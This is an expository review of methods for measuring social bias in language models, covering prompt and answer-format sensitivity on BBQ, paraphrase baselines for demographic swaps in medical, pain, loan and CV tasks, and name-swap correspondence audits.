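Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave BBQ questions on gender, race, religion and disability to 26 open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Two of their ten prompts contained no instruction. The other eight combined each of four differently worded instructions with both upper-case and lower-case option letters, so the prompts varied in both wording and format. They also ran every question with the options in three different orders,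 to reduce the effect of a model's preference for one position.

For each model, they report the gap between its highest and lowest score across the ten prompts. On the gender questions, the gap in the ambiguous-context score ranged from 0.02 to 0.22 on the scale used above. The median gap was about 0.07, which is larger than the score of 0.04 in the first invented example. Putting four solved examples in the prompt cut the gap for an instruction-following version of Google's Gemma 2 2B from 0.22 to 0.02, but the median across all 26 models barely fell.

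Changes in the number of "unknown" answers probably explain part of this. For an instruction-following Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the share of ambiguous questions correctly answered "unknown" differed by 66 percentage points between the best and worst prompts, and the bias score differed by 0.15. With solved examples in the prompt, these gaps shrank to 13 points and 0.02. Across all models, prompts that drew more "unknown" answers tended to give lower bias scores, but the correlation was only moderate, at −0.30 to −0.51 depending on the category.

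The prompt also affects how models rank on fairness. Hida and colleagues ranked the 26 models under each prompt and compared the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On the gender questions in ambiguous contexts, without solved examples, $\tau$ ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. At 0.43, roughly seven in ten pairs of models are in the same order under both prompts, and at 0.77 nearly nine in ten are. A buyer who chose between two models using one prompt would therefore usually, but not always, make the same choice using another.

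The prompt format also affected how well attempts to reduce bias worked. Hida and colleagues added each of 12 warnings to the prompts, such as a note that the sentence does not rely on stereotypes. For the instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B, the warnings that worked best in ambiguous contexts under one format tended to work best under the others. For the basic version of Gemma 2 2B, the ranking of the warnings partly reversed between some formats. Deployers who add a fairness warning should test it in the exact prompt they will use.

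### Paraphrases with a check on meaning

A reworded question may give a different bias score because the rewording changed its meaning, especially when a language model writes the paraphrases freely. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) reports significant changes in measured religious bias after a Mistral model reworded the prompts of BOLD, a benchmark in which the tested model continues a text. The rewording changed both vocabulary and sentence structure, so the result does not separate their effects.

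In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure called AUGMENT to control how the wording changes. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 make one kind of edit at a time to the contexts of BBQ questions, and left the questions and answer options unchanged. Human annotators then checked the paraphrases of 120 contexts about gender identity and accepted only those that made the requested kind of edit, kept the meaning and sounded like something a person would write.

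| Kind of edit | Example | Accepted, GPT-4o | Accepted, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | "late for the meeting" becomes "late to the meeting" | 84.9% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | "start the meeting" becomes "begin the meeting" | 84.3% | 71.0% |
| Active to passive voice | "The woman took the notes" becomes "The notes were taken by the woman" | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Formal style | "We couldn't start" becomes "We were unable to commence" | 91.9% | 88.7% |
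| African American English | "They are walking too fast" becomes "They walking too fast" | 63.6% | 80.3% |

Even with narrow instructions and worked examples, then, the two models produced many unusable paraphrases. The dialect edit can also signal the speaker's race.

People could not check paraphrases for the whole benchmark, so Chataigner and colleagues built automatic filters and compared the filters' decisions with the annotators'. The filters vary with the kind of edit. They tag each word's part of speech to detect unwanted changes, compare numerical representations of the meaning of the original and the paraphrase, and measure how predictable the paraphrase is to a language model, since awkward sentences are less predictable. For each context, the researchers picked one paraphrase at random from those that passed, or kept the original if none did. This produced ten reworded versions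 of BBQ, one for each combination of edit type and paraphrasing model.

They ran the original and the ten new versions on nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Rewording made accuracy lower or more variable for almost all of them. In ambiguous contexts, changing active voice to passive raised bias scores by up to 0.02, on BBQ's scale from −1 to 1, in the three models most sensitive to it. Synonyms had the largest effect, shifting the score of Gemma 3 12B by up to 0.08. Four of the nine models had fairly stable scores under every kind of edit.

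The largest effect, the one for synonyms, is also the least reliable. About 45% of the synonym paraphrases that annotators rejected had changed the meaning, and the automatic filter for synonyms let through more bad paraphrases than most of the other filters. In the board meeting item, replacing "taking all the notes" with "keeping the official record" would make the job sound more senior, which could reasonably change a model's answer. The figure for passive voice is better evidence about grammar, because the filter's decisions on those paraphrases closely matched the annotators'. A shift of 0.02 is small, but it would move the invented model from 0.04 to 0.06.

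These figures can't be compared directly with those of Hida and colleagues. The formula Chataigner and colleagues print for ambiguous contexts calculates the model's lean from its answers in disambiguated contexts, so a paraphrase can change the "ambiguous" score without changing how the model guesses when it lacks the facts.

### Eleven answer formats

Other experiments keep the wording of the story and question and change only the layout. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 11 presentations of the answer options, including letters, numbers, bullets and no options at all. For each, they asked the models to give the answer either before or after a rationale, which made 22 formats. They ran each format five times.

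This is format variation, and its results don't show the effect of rewording a question. Some of the changes also go beyond appearance. Leaving out the options hides that "not enough information" is an acceptable reply, which could change how often a model guesses. Asking for the rationale first lets a model work through the story before it answers.

Tang and colleagues used BBQ and the benchmark of difference awareness, which covers cases where a model should treat groups differently. For each model and category, they split the variation among the 110 scores into differences between formats and differences between repeats of the same format. If $s_{fr}$ is the score in format $f$ on run $r$, $\bar{s}_f$ the average for that format and $\bar{s}$ the average of all 110 scores, the share due to format is

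$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_f 5(\bar{s}_f-\bar{s})^2}{\sum_f\sum_r(s_{fr}-\bar{s})^2}.$$

The median share was between 0.55 and 0.90, depending on the score. These figures somewhat overestimate the effect of format, because the averages of 22 formats would differ a little by chance even if format made no difference. With five runs per format, chance alone gives an average share of 21/109, or 0.19. The third column of the table applies a standard correction for this.

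| Score | Median share due to format | After correction | Model and category pairs with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated | 0.55 | 0.44 | 106 of 117 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 0.61 | 0.52 | 95 of 117 |
| Difference awareness | 0.90 | 0.88 | 103 of 104 |
| Context awareness | 0.85 | 0.81 | 101 of 104 |

Format has a detectable effect almost everywhere, and on BBQ it accounts for about half of the variation in a typical case. However, this share doesn't show how large the effect is. If a model scores exactly 0.001 every time in one format and exactly 0.003 every time in another, format explains all the variation, but the difference is too small to matter. If a model gives nearly the same reply on every run, format will account for a high share of the variation however small its effect is.

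For the open model GLM 4.7 Flash, the disambiguated score on physical appearance was +0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another. Tang and colleagues express this as a ratio of about 57 and count it among the cases where the direction of bias reverses. The ratio is so large because the second score is almost zero. The model showed bias in one format and practically none in the other, rather than favouring different groups. The same is true of the other sign changes listed for this model on BBQ.

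The sign of a disambiguated score can also mislead when the sample is unbalanced. If the facts fit the stereotype in 55 of 100 disambiguated questions and contradict it in the other 45, a model that answers every question correctly scores +0.10. Tang and colleagues drew 200 questions from each category, and on gender identity the scores nearest to and farthest from zero are positive for all 13 models. The models may share a stereotype, but a slightly unbalanced sample would produce the same pattern. Comparisons between formats are safer, as long as every format uses the same questions.

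The highest and lowest BBQ scores across formats for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ in size but always have the same sign. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on age in ambiguous contexts ranged from 0.190 to 0.386. GPT-5.5 varied more on difference awareness, where the best possible score is 1. On one subset, it scored 0.256 in its worst format and 0.553 in its best. Format therefore affects the scores of newer and larger models too.

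Tang and colleagues also rank the 13 models in four selected categories, and many models move between the top and the bottom as the format changes. One of the four is sexual orientation in ambiguous contexts, where 12 of the 13 models score within 0.054 of zero in every format. When scores are that close, a tiny change can move a model past most of the others.

### Measuring behaviour in a conversation

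Tang and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating the answers to such questions as the measure of fairness. Their alternative, MAC-Fairness, uses the questions to start a conversation between two copies of the same model. Only one copy gets an identity, for example through the instruction "You are a Black physician". Both copies answer the question, see the answers from the previous round, and answer again.

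The measure is how often a copy switches to the other's answer when the two disagree. If the copy with an identity answers "unknown", the other answers "The woman", and the first then switches to "The woman", that counts as a shift, whether or not the new answer is correct. If the copy shifts in 30% of disagreements when told that it is Black and in 35% when told that it is White, the Black identity has lowered its shift rate by 5 percentage points relative to the White one.

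Tang and colleagues collected 8 million transcripts from eight open models, using questions from BBQ and two other benchmarks. In six combinations of model and trait, copies told they were Black, older or female were significantly more stubborn on all three benchmarks than copies told they were White, young or male. Most of these combinations involved Ministral 3 or Qwen3 models. GLM 4.7 Flash gave way more often to a partner identified as Black than to one identified as White. Chance would rarely produce even one such result on all three benchmarks in the few dozen comparisons they made, so the effects are probably real for the conditions they tested.

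All conditions used the same format, in which the models did not see the answer options and gave their rationale before their answer. Tang and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. First, it resembles natural deliberation, in which people usually weigh a matter before taking a position and have no list of options in front of them. Second, omitting the list avoids having to choose among ten arbitrary conventions for presenting it. Third, both sides of every comparison use the same format, so any effect of the format on the general level of stubbornness cancels out.

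The last argument is incomplete, because a format can change the gap between the rates as well as their general level. If showing lettered options raised the first rate in the example from 30% to 45% and the second from 35% to 45%, the gap would disappear. In the notation used for paired tests, the method measures $g(w)$ at one value of $w$. Agreement across three benchmarks suggests that the finding does not depend on one set of questions, but the finding could still depend on the format.

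MAC-Fairness is still an improvement in one respect, because it compares a model with itself under two identities instead of interpreting a single score. It is less useful to a deployer whose system does not hold discussions. The hospital group needs to know whether Laura gets a lower score than Thomas, and it can learn little about that from how readily the model changes its answers when told that it is a woman.

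### Is rigid scoring to blame?

A simpler explanation for some of these results is that the models may give much the same answers in every format, and the scoring program may misread them. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, 12 prompt templates and six general benchmarks, none of which measures bias. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared two ways of scoring. The rigid way takes the option the model rates most probable, without letting it write a reply. In the other, the model writes its answer freely and a second language model judges whether it matches the correct one.

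On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge's decisions closely matched those of human annotators. A well-written program could do as well as a judge. On mathematics problems, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

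This objection applies directly to the study by Hida and colleagues, which took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. Some of the gaps it measured may therefore reflect how a model handles option letters, and finding out how much would require scoring written replies to the same prompts. The objection applies less to the study by Tang and colleagues, in which models wrote out their answers, although a program still had to match each answer to an option.

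The averages varied less across templates than individual answers did, which limits what the results imply for fairness testing. Annotators looked at replies to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions the reply was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. An applicant whose result depends on the template would not be satisfied with a stable average, even if the deployer were.

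Second, bias can change while accuracy stays constant. A model that answers 180 of 200 ambiguous questions with "unknown" has an accuracy of 90%, however the other 20 answers are split. If 14 of them favour the stereotype and 6 go against it, the bias score is +0.04, and if the split is reversed, it is −0.04. Bias scores depend on which wrong answers the model gives, which a study of accuracy doesn't measure.

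One fairness study, *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), examined rewording and reported a small effect. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues introduced UCerF, a score from 0 (completely unfair) to 1 (perfectly fair) that compares how confidently a model links "he" and "she" to the right occupation in otherwise identical sentences. They searched their 31,756 sentences for near-duplicates, found 26 pairs that differed by at most two words, and showed the results for three. The scores within those three pairs differed by 0.027, 0.126 and 0.130.

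They call the effect of rewording on fairness evaluation "limited", which understates the two larger differences. In one, the score fell from 0.918 to 0.792 when praise for a baker's "amazing pastries" was changed to "delicious pastries". Such differences could well cancel out over thousands of sentences and leave the overall score stable, but three selected pairs can't establish this.

### Comparisons that hold in every format

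*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluation of generative models, argues that two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about its fairness if they use different prompts or settings. The figures from Tang and colleagues can be used to check when this happens. For each model, the table gives the BBQ scores in ambiguous contexts that are closest to and farthest from zero across the 22 formats.

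| Category | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.066 to 0.122 | 0.190 to 0.386 | 0.328 to 0.430 |
| Disability | 0.000 to 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.114 | 0.072 to 0.220 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.000 to −0.010 | 0.000 in all | 0.000 to 0.024 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.000 to −0.002 | 0.000 in all | 0.002 to 0.024 |

On age, GPT-5.5 is less biased than Claude Sonnet 4.6 whichever of the 22 formats a tester picks for each model, because GPT-5.5's worst score is closer to zero than Claude Sonnet 4.6's best. GPT-5.5 is also less biased than Llama 3.3 70B on both age and disability, whichever of these formats the tester picks. The ranges for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B overlap, so a tester who used a different format for each could find either one less biased.

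Whether a model passes can also depend on the format. If the limit for age bias were 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass in some of the 22 formats and fail in others, but at 0.15 it would fail in all of them. On race and sexual orientation, it scored zero in all 22 formats and would pass under any limit, although those scores may only mean that it reliably answers "unknown" when a story lacks the facts.

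The evidence for changes in layout is therefore much stronger than the evidence for changes in wording. Tang and colleagues found effects of layout in two leading models from 2026, using written answers and repeated runs. In the best-controlled test of grammar, changing active voice to passive moved bias scores by at most 0.02, in models with no more than 12 billion parameters. For the hospital group, testing a switch from the 1 to 5 scale to letters from A to E is therefore more urgent than testing a passive version of "I ran the monthly payroll".

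## Experiments that compare a demographic change with a plain paraphrase

Rewording usually shifts benchmark scores only a little, but the demographic differences in paired tests are often small too. To learn whether a model reacts to a person's sex or to any edit, a tester has to measure both effects on the same inputs. Yang and colleagues did this with 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam benchmark. They kept only diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender had no clinical relevance, so a model should give the same answer for a man and a woman.

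Swapping every gendered word changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is well within what chance would produce, which removes most of the reason to blame gender. A tester who had run only the swap would have reported that gender changes one diagnosis in seven. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time, so gender probably did affect the larger model's answers, though much less than the 7.4% figure suggests.

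### Two changes in one edit

Swapping "Thomas" for "Laura" is a compound treatment because it changes both the applicant's sex and the text, so a single pair can't show which change moved the score. The tester could also have changed the pronouns or added the line "Sex: female", and each version might move the score by a different amount. "The effect of sex on the score" has a single value only if every way of expressing the change has the same result, an assumption that statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance.

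Yang and colleagues list three ways to proceed without assuming that every version of an edit has the same effect. A tester can define the edit so narrowly that only one version exists, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over versions. They use the third and compare the average effect of the demographic edit with that of a harmless paraphrase, which they liken to a placebo.

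A paraphrase is an imperfect placebo. A placebo pill looks the same as the real one, whereas a paraphrase changes different words from those the gender swap changes. The paraphrase shows how the model reacts to edits of a given size in general, but not how it would react to the word "Laura" if that word carried no information about sex.

### Matching the paraphrase to the swap

The method first counts the tokens (words and word fragments) that the demographic edit changes in each input. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original until it has changed the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. It gets feedback on how much it has changed and has up to 50 attempts. If none is close enough, the researchers normally keep the closest attempt that changes less than the target. In one patient's message, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed a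 "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

Models react more to larger edits. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A tester who compared a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase could therefore miss a real effect of gender.

Next, the tested model answers the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase, and the researchers measure how far each new answer has moved from the original one. Their preferred measures use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. One of these is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

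$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

Suppose the hospital group's model gives "interview" a probability of 0.95 for Thomas and 0.85 for Laura. If the software always takes the likelier answer, both get an interview and the flip rate records no change. The average distribution is 0.90 for "interview" and 0.10 for "reject", so the divergence is

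$$\tfrac12\left(0.95\log_2\tfrac{0.95}{0.90}+0.05\log_2\tfrac{0.05}{0.10}\right)+\tfrac12\left(0.85\log_2\tfrac{0.85}{0.90}+0.15\log_2\tfrac{0.15}{0.10}\right)\approx 0.021.$$

If a paraphrase of Thomas's CV lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.88, its divergence is about 0.012, and the swap's divergence exceeds that by 0.009. The last step is to calculate this excess for every CV and test whether the average is above zero.

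Yang and colleagues checked the method on two cases with an obvious answer. In the positive control, they swapped a patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller of two Llama models changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, far more than after paraphrases. In the negative control, they added one year to the patient's age and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no excess change over paraphrases, and the fifth showed an excess that was barely significant at the usual threshold. The larger model showed almost no change.

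These checks show that the method can detect an effect, but an edit that changes 87% of answers is easy to detect. Simulations with weaker effects gave false alarms about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. They also showed that the divergence measures detect moderate effects that the flip rate usually misses. However, the simulated effects had random directions, raising the probability of "yes" for some patients and lowering it for others, whereas discrimination against a group would shift it mostly in one direction.

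### Medical advice for men and women

The main test of the method was a reanalysis of a published finding. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on questions such as whether a patient could manage at home or needed a clinic visit. For 100 cases, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. They concluded that these changes affected the models more than the students, but they had no paraphrase baseline.

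The study's measure of stability, mutual information, is also a problem. It measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the edited ones, and it can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer scores only 0.08 bits. Students whose answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", and who change one answer in ten, equally often in each direction, score 0.53 bits, so the measure would rank them as more stable than the model. The models in the study did give lopsided answers, almost never recommending care at home and almost always recommending tests or referrals. The original comparison was therefore doubtful even without the question of paraphrases.

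Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all of them for colourful language in the smaller model. None of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant. The total of 120 overstates the breadth of the evidence, because the five measures describe the same model's behaviour on the same 100 patients.

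The gender comparison is better matched than the style comparison, since 98% of its paraphrases came within the tolerance. The style edits typically changed more than half the tokens, and GPT-5.2 often couldn't change that many without exceeding the target. As a further check, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. The gender edits did not have a larger effect than this baseline either.

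They also tested the edits against sampling noise, as the call-centre researchers did with identical repeats. For each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, they collected ten answers to every prompt. In 14 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but 12 of these 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. Two of the 12 came from swapping gender in the larger model, and a tester who controlled only for random variation would have counted both as reactions to gender. The fall from 14 to 2 probably overstates how much paraphrasing explains, because the two tests use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding.

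Doctors' answers offer another standard of comparison. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark of 6,232 scenarios, with answers from ten doctors and five models. One analysis kept only cases where the doctors' majority answer was the same before and after the edit, since such an edit probably changed nothing medically important. The models still became less accurate, with GPT-4o losing an average of 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5 32B losing 13.0.

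The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the same cases, but this is a poor comparison because the researchers had chosen cases on which the doctors' answers were stable. The models' losses are better evidence. They show that a model can change its advice when doctors see no reason to, but not that gender was the cause, because the averages combine gender edits with changes of tone. In the full set of cases, tone changes harmed Qwen2.5's performance more than gender edits did. A model that reacts to any kind of edit would produce the same result.

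### A gender effect that exceeds the baseline

The method does detect some demographic effects. Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words and asked again.

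Here they had a prediction about direction, namely that making a person female would make "professor" less likely. They measured the model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and let $d_i$ be +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. The regression estimate is then

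$$\hat\beta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\,\Delta_i.$$

Swapping in both directions removes part of the wording problem. Suppose making men female lowers the log-odds by 0.7, and making women male raises them by 0.3. Reversing the sign of the second change gives −0.3, and averaging it with −0.7 gives an estimated effect of −0.5 for changing male to female. Both swaps also share a shift of −0.2, perhaps because edited text is slightly awkward, which cancels out in the average. A reaction to the word "she" that has nothing to do with gender would not cancel out.

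The estimates were −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model and −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and neither is plausibly due to chance. Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The models usually assigned very high probabilities to their answers, and a shift of −0.5 changes such probabilities very little. It lowers 50% to 38%, but 99.9% only to 99.8%.

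The bias is therefore real but has little practical effect on this task. It could matter more in a CV screen where many applicants are close to the cut-off. A tester who looked only at flips might miss the bias. For example, on a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's excess flip rate was no longer significant.

### Loans, visas and job offers

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) introduced DiscrimEval, an older benchmark of decisions about people, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write scenarios such as loan applications, visa requests and job offers, and kept 70 in which "yes" was the good outcome for the person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 questions. They then recorded how likely Anthropic's Claude 2.0 was to answer "yes".

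The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" between a person from a given group and a white man aged 60. If the white man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means the other person has a 73% chance. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when a name implied these traits than when the prompt stated them.

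Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the scenarios in six ways, including as a bulleted list, in emotional language and with typing errors. The direction of the differences stayed the same, but their size varied. Emotional language made them larger, and a formal list made them smaller. Testing with only one of these wordings would have shown which groups the model favoured, but could have given a misleading estimate of how much.

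*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several problems with the validity of the benchmark's questions and uses its scenarios only as a starting point.

Yang and colleagues ran the 70 scenarios on the two Llama 3.1 models, so this was not a retest of Claude 2.0. They compared 14 changes of gender, race or age with matched paraphrases. None of the 14 comparisons was statistically significant for either model, although some of the raw differences were large.

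| Change from a white man aged 60 | Shift in log-odds, Llama 3.1 8B | Shift in log-odds, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| Black | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Asian | +0.15 | +0.69 |
| Hispanic | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| Native American | +0.19 | +0.89 |
| Aged 20 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Aged 80 | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Aged 100 | −0.16 | −0.72 |

The tests behind this null result ignore the direction of a change. Suppose a white applicant has a 50% chance of "yes" in all 70 scenarios, and changing the race to Black raises it to 73% every time. Suppose a paraphrase raises it to 73% in 35 scenarios and lowers it to 27% in the other 35. The divergences are equal, so the tests show no excess effect from race, even though only the change of race gives applicants an advantage on average.

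In the table, every change of race or gender moves both models towards "yes" on average, which looks more like a consistent advantage than random noise. However, all the changes are measured against the same reference profile, which weakens this evidence because an unusual reaction to that profile would shift them all together. The reanalysis supports the conclusion that these models react about as strongly to paraphrases as to demographic details, but it doesn't show that demographic details have no consistent effect.

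### Pain treatment

Paraphrasing can also shift a model's answers in a consistent direction, as Yang and colleagues found with Q-Pain, a dataset that describes patients in pain and asks whether to treat them. The original 2021 study found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in three of those the model was more likely to refuse treatment to Asian men. Paraphrasing significantly changed the average probability of refusal in 18 of 28 comparisons, whereas random changes would mostly have cancelled out in the average.

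Four of the five demographic differences had a significant paraphrase effect alongside them, but both effects can be real. In the regression that compared them directly, with the paraphrase as the baseline, GPT-2's estimated shift for Asian men relative to white men was −0.004, practically zero. Two Qwen3 models also showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men. These tests could detect only a disadvantage, not a preference for Black patients, and all the estimates for Black men were in the direction of a preference.

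The more recent *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on the same Q-Pain cases and six new ones. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was significant after correction.

They also ran equivalence tests, in which the tester sets a margin for a negligible difference and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. All the differences in pain ratings were within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and nearly all those on Q-Pain were within a quarter of a point. This is positive evidence that the ratings hardly depended on race or sex. The evidence on opioids is weaker, since the first of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. They used only one prompt, so the result covers one wording and one answer format.

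### Is the baseline too strict?

A paraphrase that changes the meaning gives the model a good reason to change its answer. This inflates the baseline and makes a demographic effect harder to detect. Even "fairly intense" could suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense". The longer paraphrases departed further from the original meaning. To match a heavy style edit of the same message, GPT-5.2 added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which a doctor might consider relevant.

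Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It is probably greatest for the style edits, but it can't be dismissed for gender, where the paraphrase may consist of a single adjective. Chataigner and colleagues' annotators rejected many synonym edits, so a deployer should have people review the paraphrases as well as the demographic swaps.

Small samples also make effects harder to find. On MedQA, the gender swap changed 1.4 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than paraphrasing did. That would be one or two patients in a set of 100, so the null results on 100 medical cases and 70 decision scenarios do not rule out an effect that small.

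A further limitation is that Yang and colleagues used open models, none of them among today's strongest. The 70-billion-parameter models were generally steadier than the 8-billion-parameter ones, so newer and larger models may react less to paraphrases. That would lower the baseline and make a demographic effect of the same size easier to detect.

Open models were chosen partly because the divergence measures need the probabilities behind each answer, which services such as Claude do not provide. These probabilities also mean little when a model writes a long reply. A deployer can estimate the probability of a decision by repeating each prompt, but ten repeats are too few to distinguish 95% from 85% for a single applicant. Testing many applicants and averaging the results is usually cheaper.

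### What a missing excess leaves open

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) notes, when testing whether annotators rated pairs of texts as equal in quality, that failure to detect a difference is not evidence that none exists. A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial effects in their audit to find the smallest effect it could detect.

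Comparing flip rates is an especially weak way to detect an effect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a clinical system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Two runs of the same case led to different actions in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a baseline from one model or decision is a poor guide to another.

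They derive the same result as the call-centre arithmetic, that a demographic effect adds only its square to the flip rate. They also show that the flip rate can be lower than the baseline even when an effect exists. Suppose Thomas passes 70% of the time with either the original or a paraphrased CV, and Laura passes 90% of the time. With one reply to each version, the original and the paraphrase disagree in 42% of cases:

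$$0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42.$$

Thomas's and Laura's versions disagree in only 34%:

$$0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9=0.34.$$

The name swap looks less disruptive than the paraphrase, although it raises the chance of an interview by 20 percentage points. A signed test would detect this effect, because Laura gets the interview about four times as often as Thomas when their replies differ. With enough CVs, the test needs only one reply per version.

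### Unstable decisions and disadvantaged groups

Random instability and consistent disadvantage are different faults, and a system can have either or both. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured them separately by giving three systems that decide on financial complaints the same facts in the writing styles of different social groups. The share of complaints that received money differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. Priest recommends reporting both figures, since the gap between groups alone makes the systems look almost faultless, while the rate of differing decisions alone could look like discrimination.

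The paraphrase baseline helps to explain a pattern across many decisions and bears on whether women as a group are worse off, but even a high baseline does not excuse a particular decision. Suppose the hospital group's system always gives the same answer to the same text, and it rejects Laura but would have accepted the same CV with the name Thomas. If changing "payroll clerk" to "payroll assistant" would also have got her an interview, the system is arbitrary as well, but the rejection still depended on her name.

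The distinction also matters when choosing a fix. Running the model several times and taking the majority answer is a common remedy for instability. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed 39% of the disagreement in their main system this way, using five runs. But suppose Thomas passes 70% of single runs and Laura passes 50%. With a majority of five, Thomas passes 84% of the time and Laura still passes 50%. His result is more predictable, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 34.

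## Audits with applications that differ only in the name

A correspondence audit uses fictitious applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name. Labour economists test employers this way by answering job adverts with invented CVs, assigning the names at random and comparing how often each group hears back. Vohra and Ravikiran, who apply the method to language models, cite a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Experiments on human employers have documented persistent disadvantages for Black applicants, according to *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026).

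Audits that change only the name on an application are simpler to run on a language model than on employers. An employer who received the same CV under 40 names would notice, so economists send each employer a few CVs and compare averages over many employers. A tester can send a model the same CV under all 40 names in separate requests, so the applicants' qualifications can't explain a difference in the scores.

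### What a name signals

Suppose the hospital group changes "Thomas Reed" to "Minh Tran" and the score falls from 4 to 3. The model may have reacted to race, but it may also have inferred that the applicant grew up abroad. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design also can't separate race from the social class that a name suggests.

Testers often choose several names for each group so that one unusual name can't decide the result, as "Taylor" may have done in the insurance audit. This doesn't help when all the names for a group share an association. If all the Asian names in a test sound foreign to an American reader, their average score includes any penalty for foreignness, so the test is a poor guide to how the model would treat an Asian applicant called Thomas Reed.

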